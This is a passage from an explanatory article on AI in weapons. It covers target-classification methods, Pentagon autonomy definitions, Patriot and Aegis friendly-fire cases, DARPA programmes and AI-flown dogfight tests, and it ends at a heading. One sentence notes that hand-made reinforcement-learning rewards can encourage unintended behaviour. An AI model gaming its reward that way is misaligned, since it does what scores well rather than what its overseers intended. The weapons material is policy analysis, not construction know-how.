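# Artificial intelligence in weapons and the arms race between nations to build them

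## Machine learning, rule-based AI and autonomy in weapons

Military artificial intelligence is software that does tasks for armed forces that would otherwise require human perception or judgement. It steers drones, picks out vehicles in aerial video, ranks possible targets, plans operations and helps engineers design new weapons. Some of this software is decades old. More recently, neural networks became good at recognising images and small enough to run on a drone's own processor, and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East gave armies a reason to use them in large numbers.

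Governments often justify developing AI weapons by pointing to their rivals. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up their use of AI so that the country keeps its "technical overmatch", and accused competitors of fielding AI systems with little regard for human oversight. People who favour faster development accept that reasoning and add that more precise weapons can spare civilians. Advocates of limits reply that the software makes mistakes which hurried people fail to catch. Some scholars doubt that "arms race" is the right name for what states are doing. All of them rely on claims about what the software does, and much of the confusion in the debate begins with those claims.

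### Learned models and written rules

An air-defence radar joins successive echoes from one object into a track, a running record of the object's position, height, speed and heading. A person or a program has to decide whether the track is hostile.

In statistical learning, also called machine learning, engineers start with training data, here thousands of past tracks whose identity they already know. They choose a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and adjust the numbers until its outputs match the known answers as closely as they can. Given a new track, the model returns a confidence score, such as 0.83 for "hostile". Someone must also set a threshold, perhaps 0.8, above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more airliners. *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (2015) proposes a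 neural network for this task because behaviour does not divide neatly into hostile and harmless.

Accuracy figures for such models are easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 tracks cross the radar's area and 10 are hostile. The model flags 9 of those 10 and 5% of the other 990. The operator sees about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false positives (tracks wrongly flagged as hostile), even though the model has labelled 95% of all tracks correctly. A score of 0.83 can be read as an 83% chance that a track is hostile only if the developers have checked the scores against real outcomes in conditions like those of the battlefield.

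Symbolic AI does the same job with explicit rules, logic or search. A programmer might write a rule that labels a track hostile if it gives no reply to a friend-or-foe signal, lies outside every civil air corridor, is coming closer and flies faster than 200 metres per second. Logic lets the program chain rules together, so that "hostile" plus "within range" yields "alert the battery". Search lets it compare courses of action, for instance by trying different pairings of interceptors with incoming aircraft and keeping the best. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) applies a related design to air defence, with software agents that keep explicit records of beliefs, goals and intended actions. An investigator can trace a wrong label to the rule that produced it, but rules cover only what their writer foresaw. The rule above would label an airliner hostile if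 it strayed outside the civil corridors and approached at cruising speed with a broken transponder.

A program can also derive rules from examples. To grow a decision tree, it tries many yes-or-no questions ("is it faster than 200 metres per second?") on tracks already labelled hostile or harmless, keeps the question that best separates the two groups, and repeats the process within each branch. The finished tree can be read as a set of if-then rules.

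### A hybrid on the same task

A hybrid system combines learned parts with explicit rules. When the learned part is a neural network, engineers also call the system neuro-symbolic. Such systems date back to at least 2004, when *A Concurrent Fuzzy-Neural Network Approach for Decision Support Systems*, a project with Australia's defence research organisation, combined a neural network with experts' rules to advise pilots and mission commanders in air combat. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a recent hybrid system that uses a combat aircraft's radar to classify aerial targets and predict their intent.

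The program analyses flight data in one-second slices. Three learned classifiers use height, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and radar cross-section (how strongly the object reflects radar) to assign degrees of belief to eight types of object, from missile to small civilian aircraft. Each classifier alone identified the right type in 74% to 81% of slices. The program discounts each classifier by its error rate, so the one with 81% accuracy has 0.19 of its belief assigned to "could be anything".

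The program also treats two pairs of aircraft differently because they look alike on radar: bombers and airliners, and military and civilian helicopters. If a classifier gives 0.40 to "bomber" and 0.35 to "airliner", the program moves 0.70 of the combined 0.75 to a joint answer, "bomber or airliner". The remaining 0.05, the gap between the two scores, stays with the separate types. The program then merges the three classifiers' scores with one another and with those from earlier slices.

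The written rules come in when the program judges intent. Bhutia and colleagues took three of them from fighter-pilot doctrine:

- the other aircraft is getting closer;
- its nose points towards one's own aircraft;
- if it is behind, it is flying in broadly the same direction.

For each one-second slice, the program calculates the fraction of the time that each of three rules holds. A decision tree then uses these fractions, along with three numbers for how threatening the probable aircraft type is, to classify the aircraft as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. Because a pilot's intentions can change in flight, the program discards the old evidence and starts again if a new slice contradicts the earlier classification strongly enough.

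Bhutia and colleagues report 88% accuracy on type and 93% on intent. These figures are weak evidence of performance in the air. The team generated all 4,000 flights by computer because security concerns keep real combat data from the public. They counted a stretch of flight as an attack when the target pointed at the aircraft and closed on it, and two of their three rules test for nearly the same thing. The simulated airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, which is the same range as the simulated bombers and less than half a real airliner's cruising speed. When scoring whole flights, the team accepted "bomber or airliner" as correct for either one. That is a sensible warning to give a pilot, but the pilot would still not know whether firing would kill airline passengers.

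### The kill chain

Classifying a track is one step in what soldiers call the kill chain, the process of finding a target, striking it and assessing the result. Militaries can use both machine learning and rule-based software at every step.

| Step | Learned software | Rules, logic and search |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Models scan video, satellite images or radio signals for likely objects | Filters by area, time or known radio frequency |
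| Identify and track | Classifiers name the object and recognise it again from frame to frame | Equations of motion join sightings into a track; if-then checks test its identity |
| Choose | Models score how likely or how valuable a target is | No-strike lists, priority tables, search over pairings of weapons and targets |
| Strike | Image matching keeps the weapon on its target in the last stretch | Autopilots, geographic limits, conditions for breaking off |
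| Assess | Models compare pictures from before and after | Rules for when to recommend a second strike |

An error early in the chain carries through to later steps. If a classifier mislabels a bus as an armoured vehicle and nobody checks, good guidance software makes the outcome worse by steering the missile into the bus.

### Decision support, terminal guidance and autonomous weapons

People often call three different uses of this software "killer robots". A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. Terminal guidance is automatic steering over the last stretch of flight, usually after a person has picked the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

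The last definition follows US Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose terms are used in much of the international debate. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without waiting for an operator, even if an operator is supervising it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. This category includes weapons with terminal guidance. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may also find, identify and prioritise targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

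The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop". The earlier version did not contain the phrase either, as *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out. Under the 2023 text, designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

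The directive may soon change. In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the definitions here are from the January 2023 version.

Analysts disagree most about whether decision-support software counts as part of a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, divide the use of force into the decision to start an operation, the process of choosing targets within it, and the use of particular weapons against those targets. They place decision-support software in the middle stage and argue that it is not a weapon, because people decide whether to pass its suggestions on to the operators who fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*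 argues instead that the whole kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right. The definition matters because the Pentagon's directive leaves out systems that are not weapons, so its tests and approvals do not apply to a program that proposes a thousand targets to a tired staff. Horowitz and Kahn are right that a person stands between the program and the strike, but establishing how much that person does requires evidence rather than a definition.

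### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Horowitz and Kahn also object to asking whether a weapon is autonomous, and would ask instead how autonomous it is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. They say this depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* (2020), in a US Air Force journal, had already argued for a spectrum of autonomy based on functions.

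Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. An operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. Changing that procedure would turn the Altius from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any change to the drone itself, so an inspector examining it might be unable to tell which it was.

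Jamming also makes it harder to distinguish terminal guidance from autonomous target selection. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz described Ukrainian weapons that can continue to the target when the radio link fails in the last kilometre, using software that may hold a library of permitted targets. This is terminal guidance if the weapon keeps to the vehicle its pilot chose, but if it is allowed to pick another vehicle from the library, it has begun to select targets itself.

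Even the Pentagon's term "specific target group" is imprecise. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not all tanks of a given model. Just Security describes a drone swarm launched against a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

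Autonomous weapons can also differ greatly from one another. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, attacks radar transmitters, which civilians seldom operate in a war zone. A drone permitted to attack any armoured vehicle across a whole district for several hours would have far more opportunities for error. Classifying weapons only as autonomous or not leaves out important differences in the range of permitted targets, the area, the time allowed and the chance to call off the attack.

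Supporters of a ban object that law needs clear lines, and that describing autonomy as a spectrum is a way to avoid drawing them. Horowitz was also the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision of the directive, and a graded approach leaves armed forces more latitude than a prohibition would. But the law can set limits on things that vary by degree, as it does with speed limits. Verification is the harder problem for a treaty, because a permitted weapon may differ from a forbidden one only in a software setting or a standing order.

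### Terms from law and strategy

Human control is the degree to which a person understands, decides on and can stop a use of force. Diplomats and officials use several similar terms, including "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but have not agreed on exactly what any of them means. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that their wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement varies with the setting. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can leave a person formally in charge while the software's output in effect determines the decision.

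International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, whatever the weapon, and three of its duties come up constantly in the debate over autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets. They must not attack when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The main forum where states have argued over whether autonomous weapons need further rules is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus.

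A security dilemma exists when one state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. This can happen even when no state wants a war. An arms race is a rapid, competitive build-up in which rivals respond to each other's military efforts. Two states that both buy drones because drones have become cheap are not in an arms race. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including the use of nuclear weapons.

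### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on these matters comes from programme histories, engineering tests, laboratory studies, battlefield reporting, records of casualties and damage, budgets, war games, surveys and diplomatic papers, with theory to connect them. Secrecy limits nearly all of it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss how the directive's review applied to any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department still disclosed little. Manufacturers talk more freely, but they have products to sell, and Just Security warns that contractors will often describe a system in whatever way helps them win the contract. A company may therefore call a weapon "autonomous" because it chooses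 its own targets, or because it can hold its course when the radio fails.

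## Programme histories: rule-based weapons and the move to machine learning

Before the 2010s, most military AI was symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote its rules by hand. Some of this software planned how to move armies, and some decided what a missile battery should treat as a threat. The record now covers more than forty years and includes failures in combat and projects that were never used in combat.

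### Strategic Computing and the Gulf War planners

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched Strategic Computing, a ten-year attempt to build intelligent machines for war. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, reproduces the plan's pyramid diagram, with new chips and computers at the base, AI functions such as vision and speech above them, and military applications at the top. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* lists the three main applications as a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. DARPA chose them partly because they would interest the armed services.

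According to a history in War on the Rocks, the programme was linked to the Reagan administration's Cold War defence budgets, cost more than $1 billion and "over-promised and under-delivered". DARPA did use it to support useful computing projects, including the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors working in parallel, and MOSIS, a service that had chips made for university researchers. The vehicle followed roads in trials, but shadows and changing light caused errors in its vision software, and it never became something an army could use. In 1985, the budget for American military AI made the technology look far more capable than it was.

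DARPA had more success with logistics. To deploy an army, planners must assign thousands of units and loads to particular aircraft, ships, ports and days, and one late ship can disrupt everything scheduled after it. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) let them edit a deployment plan on screen and test whether the available transport could carry it out. According to an encyclopedia article, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, engineers built a working prototype in eight weeks and delivered it at the start of Operation Desert Storm in 1991. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack completed the specification, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (1992), almost two years later.

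There are reasons to doubt a US Department of Commerce report's statement that DART's use in the Gulf repaid everything the government had spent on AI research over 30 years. A different program, ADANS, scheduled the airlift to the Gulf, which had been running for five months when Desert Storm began. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes how the Military Airlift Command and Oak Ridge National Laboratory got ADANS working within three months, for an operation that averaged more than 100 missions a day. Working out DART's share of any savings would require knowing how planners would have managed without it.

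### How automatic defences decide to fire

A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop a missile that appears over the horizon, so navies built defences that can find, choose and strike a target automatically.

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun in service since 1980, follows a handful of rules. Its radar measures an object's speed and direction, and its computer calculates whether the object's path threatens the ship. If the object meets the criteria and the crew has switched on automatic firing, the gun shoots, tracks both the target and its own bullets, and corrects its aim. The crew can order it to hold fire. Its range of roughly a mile limits the damage a wrong classification can do.

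Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles with a much longer range. Its crews set conditional rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. One statement might cover any unidentified track within 20 kilometres, flying low and closing fast. The crew also chooses what happens when a track meets the conditions, from an alert on a screen to a launch without further approval. As with the Altius drone, the crew's choice determines whether the system acts as an autonomous weapon.

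People can also misread an automatic system that is working properly. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Supporters of automation can reasonably cite this case.

Patriot, the US Army's missile-defence battery, sorts radar tracks into aircraft and several kinds of missile. It shows operators the results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. It also sends aircraft a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.

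Patriot's first notorious failure came in February 1991, when it did not stop a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. According to the official report, quoted in The Register (2004), the cause was software in the battery's weapons control computer. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but its binary value for one tenth was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

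### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But a battery could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a US Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight profile matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile in the Patriot's computer, and the crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no answer, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure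 that the cockpit instruments did not show. The coalition also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Royal Air Force inquiry found that the programmed criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

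On 2 April a Patriot battery in central Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. With each report, the crews became more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Because the two batteries used the same kind of radar and software, their agreement was much weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent sources would have been.

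US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Investigators found no negligence in that case, and the command disciplined nobody over the F/A-18 shootdown. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in earlier exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control.

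Hawley's 2007 study for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the errors to a problem already seen in operational tests. Patriot had misclassified tracks, but developers had not fully fixed this and crew training had not included the warnings. Hawley describes what followed as automation bias. According to the study, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide, whereas the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. Even a minute was of limited use, because the crew had no other view of the sky and had not been trained to doubt the icon. When the Army tested revised software in 2006, Hawley's team again saw friendly-fire errors of the same kind.

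Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries (18%) hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success.

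### Gaps in the accident record

These two cases are unusually well documented because air forces notice when their own aircraft fail to return, and can then examine the wreckage and question witnesses. Even so, the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Central Command took 20 months to release a summary of the F/A-18 inquiry, which does not explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

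Official summaries can also leave out software problems. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived, and a second missile narrowly missed another jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to limited joint training, poor cohesion and the crew's failure to back one another up. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the full investigation, adds that the ship's IFF system had repeatedly failed and that the sailors on watch did not know. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other Aegis ships. The investigators still held the captain responsible because other available information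 should have prevented the shot.

In other cases the public does not know which weapon fired. Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait during the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Congressional Research Service data cited in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous sources cited by the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Because these accounts conflict, the losses are not evidence for or against Patriot's software.

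Accident histories are good evidence of how a system fails when its operators are tired and their radios are broken. Armed forces rarely publish near misses or the false alarms that operators overruled, so it is hard to estimate from these histories how often a system fails.

### A wrong rule and a wrong model

The British investigators identified exactly what was wrong with Patriot's criteria and how to change them. Engineers identified the 1991 clock error even more precisely, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the Scud hit.

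Suppose that Patriot had instead used a neural network trained on tracks in which nearly every friendly aircraft answered the IFF signal. Training might have produced a model that gave any descending jet that did not answer a high score for "missile". The mistake would be spread across perhaps millions of numbers rather than contained in a line of code, and engineers would have to find it by varying the inputs and watching the score. They could then add examples of friendly aircraft with broken transponders and retrain the model, but DARPA warns in *ANSR*, its description of the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, that retraining "is not guaranteed to eliminate defects".

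Rules that people can read also have problems. Patriot's misclassifications persisted even after tests had exposed them. Narrower criteria would also have been risky, because a battery that recognised only Iraq's known missiles might have failed to respond to one that Iraq had bought in secret.

### Why image recognition moved to neural networks

Radar gives a program a few meaningful numbers, such as height and speed, and people can write rules about those. A photograph consists of millions of pixel values, and a tank's pixels change with the angle, the light, the mud and the camouflage netting. For years engineers designed programs to pick out edges, corners and textures, and then trained a simple classifier on the results. A deep neural network learns both which features to use and how to classify images from them. Its early layers typically respond to edges and its later ones to combinations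 of edges, such as wheels.

Neural networks were decades old, but they needed large collections of labelled pictures and fast graphics processors, and by 2012 researchers had both. In that year's ImageNet contest, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton left the right label out of its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. Most researchers in the field switched to neural networks within a few years, and in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to apply the technique to drone video.

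### Where rules remain, and DARPA's attempts to combine them with learning

Rules still suit tasks whose requirements people can state, such as keeping a drone out of a forbidden area or planning its route. DARPA (2022) argued that learned systems lack transparency and robustness, and that symbolic systems "can be assured" but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. It tried to combine the two in ANSR. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists ANSR's budget as rising from $9.6 million in 2023 to $19 million in 2025, with $4 million planned for 2026. The total is less than a twentieth of what Strategic Computing cost. According to Space War, DARPA planned to start in game-like simulations and finish with a fully autonomous reconnaissance mission in a live exercise.

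One ANSR-funded team published results from the simulation stage in *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024). The team gave a simulated drone five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a 500-by-500-metre neighbourhood with forbidden zones. Neural networks detected the cars and classified their type and colour. A symbolic world model combined repeated sightings and discarded impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. Search algorithms then planned the route around obstacles and forbidden zones.

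The hybrid found 61.8% of the cars, compared with 29.6% for a system that joined a leading vision-language model to a standard route planner. Without the world model, the hybrid's success rate fell to 40.3%, which suggests that explicit reasoning accounted for much of its performance. However, a "success" required only one correct report within 5 metres of the car, and false reports carried no penalty. About 40% of the entries in the hybrid's end-of-mission reports were wrong. The drone also started with a perfect map of obstacles and knew its exact position, which would not be the case for a drone being jammed over a battlefield.

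Hybrid systems are still vulnerable to errors in their learned parts. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), which combines a neural network with safety rules to choose landing sites for drones, identifies this as its main limitation. If the network labels people as grass, a rule against landing on people will not protect them.

Engineers can at least check the rules exhaustively. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking behaviour trees, which are controllers that repeatedly run through conditions and actions in a fixed order. The tool translates the tree and its surroundings into a mathematical model. A second program, called a model checker, then examines every state the model can reach and either confirms a requirement or returns a sequence of events that breaks it. When the team recreated a drone controller from earlier research, they found a previously unreported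 violation of its battery-priority requirement. Such a proof covers only what the model includes, and it assumes, for instance, that the surroundings stay still during each pass through the tree.

DARPA opened CLARA, another programme on learning and reasoning, in early 2026. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) presents it as exploratory work in the Pentagon's basic research budget category. DARPA capped each award at $2 million over two years (DARPA, 2026).

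## Test results: how learned systems fly, detect and plan

Controlled tests can provide the failure rates that accident records lack, because the organisers count every attempt. But the results depend heavily on the opponent, the weather and the rules, which the organisers also choose.

### AlphaDogfight

Engineers have tried to automate air combat since the 1950s, and some wrote rules for each situation a pilot might meet. In reinforcement learning, they instead give a program a score to maximise and let it learn by trial and error how to raise it. Many times a second, the program, called an agent, takes in the aircraft's position, speed and angle, moves the controls and receives a reward, which adds to the score or, if negative, lowers it. Training adjusts the agent's neural network so that the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high score. The method suits simulators,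 where an agent can crash many times without damaging a real aircraft.

DARPA tested learned systems in close-range air combat in the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020. Eight teams, from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin, had less than a year to build an agent that could fly a simulated F-16. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe the scoring in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An aircraft did damage automatically whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a cone 2 degrees wide extending from its nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, where *d* is the distance in feet, so an opponent held at 1,000 feet lost health four times as fast as one held at 2,500. Any aircraft that dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet lost immediately.

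An untrained agent almost never gets its opponent into such a thin cone by accident, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues, most of them at Lockheed Martin, added smaller rewards for the intermediate steps that experts value. They trained three networks on different rewards, then a fourth that chose which of the three should fly at any moment. Their method also rewarded variety by maximising the expected total of *r* + α*H*, where *r* is the reward at each step, *H* (entropy) measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible actions, and α is the weight given to *H*. Without such a bonus, an agent can settle early on a mediocre tactic and never try anything better.

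DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) point out in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that hand-made rewards can also encourage behaviour that nobody wanted. They ran the contest at Johns Hopkins University and trained their own practice opponents mainly by self-play. The newest version of an agent fought stored copies of earlier versions, and it faced the stronger copies more often. Once it won often enough, they stored a copy of it and began training the next version.

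Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained its agent on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 other agents with different rewards and network designs. On 20 August 2020 the agent won all five fights against "Banger", a pilot who had graduated from an instructor course and flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours. Pope and colleagues report that their agent, which came second, also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0.

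Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. An agent that won only 55% of its fights would sweep a set of five about one time in 20. The test conditions matter more than the sample size. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and angle of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Banger saw matching information in a virtual-reality headset, but a person cannot use it to hold a 2-degree cone on a target as steadily as software can. Heron's agent won mostly with head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules restrict because the aircraft might collide. Those rules require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart, and Aviation Week reports that both sides routinely broke that limit. Banger said years of training under the rules had made pilots reluctant to try such shots.

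DARPA's people were cautious about the result. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, on the "limited environment" of the contest. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes a commentator at the event making the same point. Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone".

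### The X-62A against a piloted F-16

AI agents next flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that experimental software can fly with pilots in the cockpit. They flew it 12 times in December 2022, all against simulated opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). DARPA (2023) said that the flights had no major problems but that the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulator.

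In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first dogfights in the air between an AI-flown and a human-flown F-16. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that, for safety, the agents began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The pilots on board the X-62A could disengage the software at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

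In the X-62A flights, the agents had to follow safety rules that had not been enforced in the simulator. The team wrote those rules into the software and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code across 21 flights, sometimes revising the software within a day. Breaking Defense reports DARPA's statement that the X-62A never violated the norms for safe flight.

The test therefore supports a claim about safety, but it is much weaker evidence of skill, because officials declined to reveal how many fights the X-62A won, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The agents also had an easier view of the fight than a combat pilot would. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reports that the X-62A work still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments such as jamming,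 and adversaries that do not cooperate. Without sensors, an agent needs to be given its opponent's position, which an enemy will not provide.

### Combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

Most modern air combat starts beyond visual range, with radar and missiles. In three flights over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025, an agent named Centaur, built by the German company Helsing, took control of a Swedish Gripen E fighter in this kind of engagement. Airframer reports that Centaur used the Gripen's own sensors and told the safety pilot when to fire. On the third flight, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, it faced a crewed Gripen D, and the testers varied the speeds, angles and starting positions. This test was harder than the X-62A's in one respect, because Centaur had to track a real aircraft with real sensors. Breaking Defense based its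 account on a statement by Saab, which makes and sells the Gripen.

In December 2025, off California, the US Navy tested software called Hivemind with two real jets, a virtual F/A-18 and simulated enemies that acted only as programmed. Hivemind flew the real jets, BQM-177As that normally serve as targets for gunnery practice, according to its maker, Shield AI (2026). The virtual F/A-18 led the mission, and the two jets moved to defend the patrol areas when the simulated enemies approached, according to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command.

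The Air Force tested its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, in 2026. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that an F-22 pilot had directed one of them, the YFQ-44A, in flight. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind had flown several of the drones together and carried out long-range tactics against aircraft.

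They have also fired missiles. Udinmwen (2026), in *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*, covered the US Air Force's first live shot in July. A Turkish Kızılelma and an Australian MQ-28 had each already destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile in late 2025. The other American type, the YFQ-42A, then fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at a "digital target", according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. A shot at a target that exists only in software can show that the missile leaves the bay cleanly and that the aircraft passes it the right data, but not that the missile would have hit a manoeuvring jet.

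On 3 December 2026 four of these drones left Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. By then the Air Force had ordered both types into production (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Learning to fight in groups may take longer than learning to fly. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) finds that reinforcement-learning research on long-range air combat still mostly covers one-on-one fights. It also finds that the more closely a simulator matches the real aircraft, sensors and weapons, the more of an agent's training carries over to flight.

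### Why an accurate detector raises so many false alarms

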